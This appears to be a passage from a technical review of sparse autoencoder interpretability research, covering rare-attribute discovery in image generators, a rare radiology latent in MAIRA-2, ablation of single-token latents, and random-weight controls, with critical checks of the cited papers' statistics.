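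Matryoshka autoencoders should show less absorption, because a small first group of latents has to reconstruct every input on its own. If the iron latent isn't in that group, the general latent has to fire on "iron" to reduce the group's error.

### Rare attributes in text-to-image models

In *RAIGen*, Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Matryoshka autoencoders to look for attributes that text-to-image models can produce but seldom do, such as a female doctor for the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They didn't specify the attributes in advance, so they needed a way to choose promising latents from the 2,048 in the first group.

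For each prompt, they generated 5,000 images and recorded the activations inside the model. They then gave each latent a Minority Score:

s = d × (1 − ν)

Here ν is the share of images on which the latent fires, and d is the latent's distinctiveness. To calculate d, they used CLIP, a network that represents an image's content as a vector. They averaged the CLIP vectors of all the images, weighted by the latent's activation, and measured the angular distance between this average and the unweighted one. They rescaled both ν and d to run from 0 to 1 across the latents.

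Three invented latents show why both terms matter.

| Latent | ν | d | Minority Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on a few unrelated images | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Doctor in a white coat | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Doctor in a framed portrait | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The first latent fires least often, but it fires on unrelated images whose CLIP vectors point in different directions, so their average is close to the average for all images. The second latent is the most distinctive because it responds to a clear visual concept, but that concept is common. The third latent ranks first only on the combined score.

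Sreelatha and colleagues first tested firing frequency alone on artificial data with known features, where the rank correlation between a latent's firing rate and the frequency of its matched feature was about 0.99. Frequency was much less useful in a real model. For the doctor prompt in the image generator SDXL, they took the top ten latents under each rule and asked GPT-5.2 to describe what was common to the images that most strongly activated each latent.

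| Ranking rule | Latents with no identifiable attribute | Average share of images with the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest firing frequency | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| Highest distinctiveness | 10% | 25.7% |
| Highest Minority Score | 20% | 15.0% |

When a rarely firing latent had an identifiable attribute, the attribute was usually rare, but most rarely firing latents had none. Sreelatha and colleagues suggest that those without one may be dead or respond to odd low-level details. This problem did not appear in the artificial test because nearly every latent there matched a real feature.

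The table covers a single prompt, and the difference between 10% and 20% is one latent. The 62.5% can't come from ten latents, though it would fit five out of eight. For four other professions, between 70% and 100% of the latents chosen by the Minority Score had an identifiable attribute, which suggests the score's result isn't specific to doctors.

The score excludes common latents but ranks the rest almost entirely by distinctiveness, so it is less sensitive to rarity than its name implies. For example, a latent with a ν of 0.001 is 50 times rarer than one with a ν of 0.05, but 1 − ν rises only from 0.95 to 0.999. This increases the score by about 5%, which a similarly small difference in distinctiveness can outweigh.

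The attributes it found were not extremely rare, appearing on average in about 20% of images from both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. Twenty-five people looked at sets of ten Stable Diffusion images and found each attribute in an average of 0.7 images per set for CEOs and 2.6 for sheriffs. For comparison, Sreelatha and colleagues grouped SDXL's images by their CLIP vectors and described the smallest groups. Across six professions, the attributes found this way appeared in an average of 44% of images (the paper prints 37%, but its six figures average 44%), compared with 18% for the attributes found with latents.

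The design of the autoencoder also affected which attributes it found. With 1,280 latents in the first group, it missed some demographic attributes, such as Black skin, that it found with 2,048. But more latents can also split up common concepts. An ordinary autoencoder had one latent for the right eye and another for the left. Both looked like minority attributes because each fired selectively, even though eyes are common in photographs of doctors.

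None of this shows that the image generator depends on these latents. Sreelatha and colleagues made the attributes more frequent by adding them to the prompt, not by changing the latents. The experiment confirms that the model can produce the attributes when prompted, which a user could have learned without an autoencoder.

### A rare latent in a radiology model

Medical text provides an example of a much rarer latent with a clear description. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) studies MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. One of the autoencoder's 16,384 latents fired on only 159 of 500,000 token positions, or 0.03%. A description generated by GPT-4o links it to elevation of the hemidiaphragm, meaning one side of the diaphragm sits too high.

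To score the description, they gave it to GPT-4o with new pieces of text and asked whether the latent would fire on each. The F1 was 0.97. Where possible, half the test examples came from the strongest fifth of the latent's activations and half from positions where it did not fire. A fifth of 159 is about 32, so the score probably depends on no more than about 30 positive examples.

The high F1 is good evidence that the latent's strongest activations fit the description, but little evidence about how often the latent misses the concept. If the description also fitted 3% of the silent positions, a balanced test with 100 of them would have about three errors, which is compatible with an F1 of 0.97. But 3% of all the silent positions would be about 15,000, nearly 100 times the 159 on which the latent fired. The true number could be far lower, but a small balanced test can't establish that.

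Bouzid and colleagues found no correlation between a latent's firing rate and its F1 across the dictionary. Neither a high nor a low firing rate guaranteed a good description. One latent fired on 99.3% of positions but scored 0.40. Of all latents, 46% scored below 0.5 and only 1.8% scored above 0.75. The hemidiaphragm latent therefore shows that a search can find a clear, rarely firing latent, but not that such latents are usually this clear.

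In steering, researchers add a latent's output vector to the model's activations to make the latent's concept appear in the model's report. Among 50 latents with an F1 above 0.85, those that fired more often did tend to produce more of the intended change (a rank correlation of 0.40). Bouzid and colleagues suggest that the model represents frequent concepts better. If so, steering with a rare latent might work poorly even when the latent has a good description.

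They also found that they had accidentally reversed the order of the Matryoshka group sizes, making the first group the largest instead of the smallest. This appears to have made the latents slightly less interpretable overall, and would also have weakened the pressure on general latents to cover their own cases.

### Latents for single words

A latent for one word is easier to check than a latent for a concept such as an elevated hemidiaphragm, because anyone can see whether the word is present. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million latents from autoencoders for six language models. They looked at the 20 tokens that most activated each latent and applied three rules:

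- The highest activation had to exceed the second-highest by at least 30% of its own value.
- One word and its variants had to fill at least 60% of the 20 places.
- The token had to begin a new word, which excluded fragments from the middles of words.

These rules can count a latent as "single-token" even if it responds to several tokens. One latent for "Parks" also responded to "parking" and "Recreation". Since the rules use only the strongest activations, a latent that meets them could also fire weakly on many other words.

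In GPT-2 Small, 364 of 294,912 latents (0.12%) passed, and 331 of them were in the first layer. Cho and colleagues report the share as 1.48% because they divide the count for all 12 layers by the number of latents in one layer.

If autoencoders readily learned latents for rare words, rare words should be well represented among the 331. The table shows how frequent each latent's main token was.

| Frequency rank of the token | Single-token latents | Other latents |
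|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 5.7% | 20.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 66.5% | 26.7% |
| Rarer than 10,000 | 27.8% | 52.9% |

Single-token latents were most common for words of middling frequency. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the percentages imply roughly one such latent per 41 tokens in the middle group, one per 53 in the most frequent group and one per 440 in the rarest group. The rate in the rarest group may be low partly because word fragments, which are probably numerous among rare tokens, were excluded.

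Dictionary size is a plausible explanation. The layer has 24,576 latents, and under Zipf's law, a token that occurs once in every 24,576 tokens of text would rank about 2,200th in frequency. The relationship that Templeton and colleagues found implies that most tokens much rarer than that should have no latent of their own. Cho and colleagues also report that widening the GPT-2 autoencoders from four to 32 times the length of the model's vector raised the share of single-token latents from 0.8% to 1.48%. Larger dictionaries therefore contained many more single-token latents, though these figures don't show whether the additional latents were for rarer words.

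### Ablating single-token latents

Cho and colleagues then tested whether these latents affect the model. They covered 208 layers across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, including every layer or all but the last in each. They selected latents whose output vectors pointed towards one token's input vector. They then removed each latent's contribution wherever it fired and compared the change in that token's logit with the change from removing random latents with similar activations.

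The logit fell significantly more for the single-token latents in 178 of the 208 layers, but the falls were often tiny. The median was between 0.002 and 0.027 in six of the seven combinations, and 0.37 in the seventh, Llama-3.1-8B. A fall of 0.005 reduces a token's odds by only 0.5%. Average falls were larger than the medians in late layers. They reached about 0.2 in the last quarter of Gemma-2-2B, for example.

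A latent for "zirconium" fires when the model has just read that word and is predicting the next one. Cho and colleagues measured the logit for "zirconium" at that position, which is an unusual choice. A fall in this logit shows that the latent contributes to the signal for its own token, but not that the model needs the latent to predict the next word.

Cho and colleagues also checked whether the token kept its place in the ranking of possible tokens, using the vector immediately after the ablation. They count a token as recovered if it stays within about twice its previous rank. This happened for 96–98% of latents from the LlamaScope family of autoencoders and 62–71% for the Gemma-2 models. The researchers conclude that LlamaScope latents are redundant, meaning that other latents carry enough of the same signal to compensate.

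The paper's abstract attributes this difference to the autoencoders and describes it as a comparison on the same base model. But LlamaScope was used only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size, and the other families were used only on other models, so the models could be responsible for the difference. When Cho and colleagues compared two other families on the same Gemma models, using 627 pairs of latents for the same tokens, recovery was almost equal (67.5% and 65.6%).

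### Does a specialist belong to the model or to the autoencoder?

Comparisons that held the model fixed provide better evidence that the autoencoder matters. Cho and colleagues compared TopK autoencoders on the second layer of Gemma-2-2B that had the same dictionary size but different numbers of latents active at once.

| Latents active per token | Average change in the token's logit after ablation |
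|---|---|
| 25 | −0.152 |
| 50 | −0.094 |
| 75 | −0.060 |
| 100 | −0.036 |

The model was the same in every row, yet the average single-token latent appeared four times as important in the first autoencoder as in the last. This is probably because when fewer latents can fire, each accounts for more of the vector, so removing one removes more of the model's signal. JumpReLU autoencoders, a different type, showed no such trend, so the effect depends on the training method.

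Results for individual words could differ even more between autoencoders. When Cho and colleagues ablated the latent for "al", as in "et al.", in a later layer of the same model, that token's logit fell by 0.38 with one autoencoder and by 2.72 with another. Ablations disturbed roughly the same number of later layers in 93% of autoencoder pairs for words from code and mathematics, but in only 29% for function words.

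A model can therefore contain information about a rare concept even when no latent isolates it, and the size of a latent's effect partly depends on how the autoencoder divides up that information. Before attributing a specialist to the model, researchers should look for it in several autoencoders trained with different settings. They could also test for one without autoencoders, by subtracting the model's average activation vector on matched common inputs from its average on rare inputs. If removing the resulting direction from the model's activations raises the loss mainly on new rare inputs, the model has a specialised direction, whether or not any autoencoder assigns a latent to it.

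### Autoencoders trained on random networks

A latent can also reflect the text instead of anything the model has learned. Even a transformer with random weights gives different words different vectors, and an autoencoder trained on those vectors can learn to tell the words apart. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders trained on ordinary language models with ones trained on the same architectures with random weights. Language models described the latents and tested the descriptions, and both sets of latents received broadly similar interpretability scores.

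This is a particular concern for single-token latents in early layers. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of them were in the first layer, and their output vectors were fairly similar to their tokens' input vectors (an average cosine similarity of 0.67). A layer that did little more than pass on each token's identity could produce latents like these.

Searches for latents therefore need the same random-weight control as searches for neurons. The researcher has to train a second autoencoder on the randomised copy of the model, with the same text and settings, and then apply the same selection rules to its latents.
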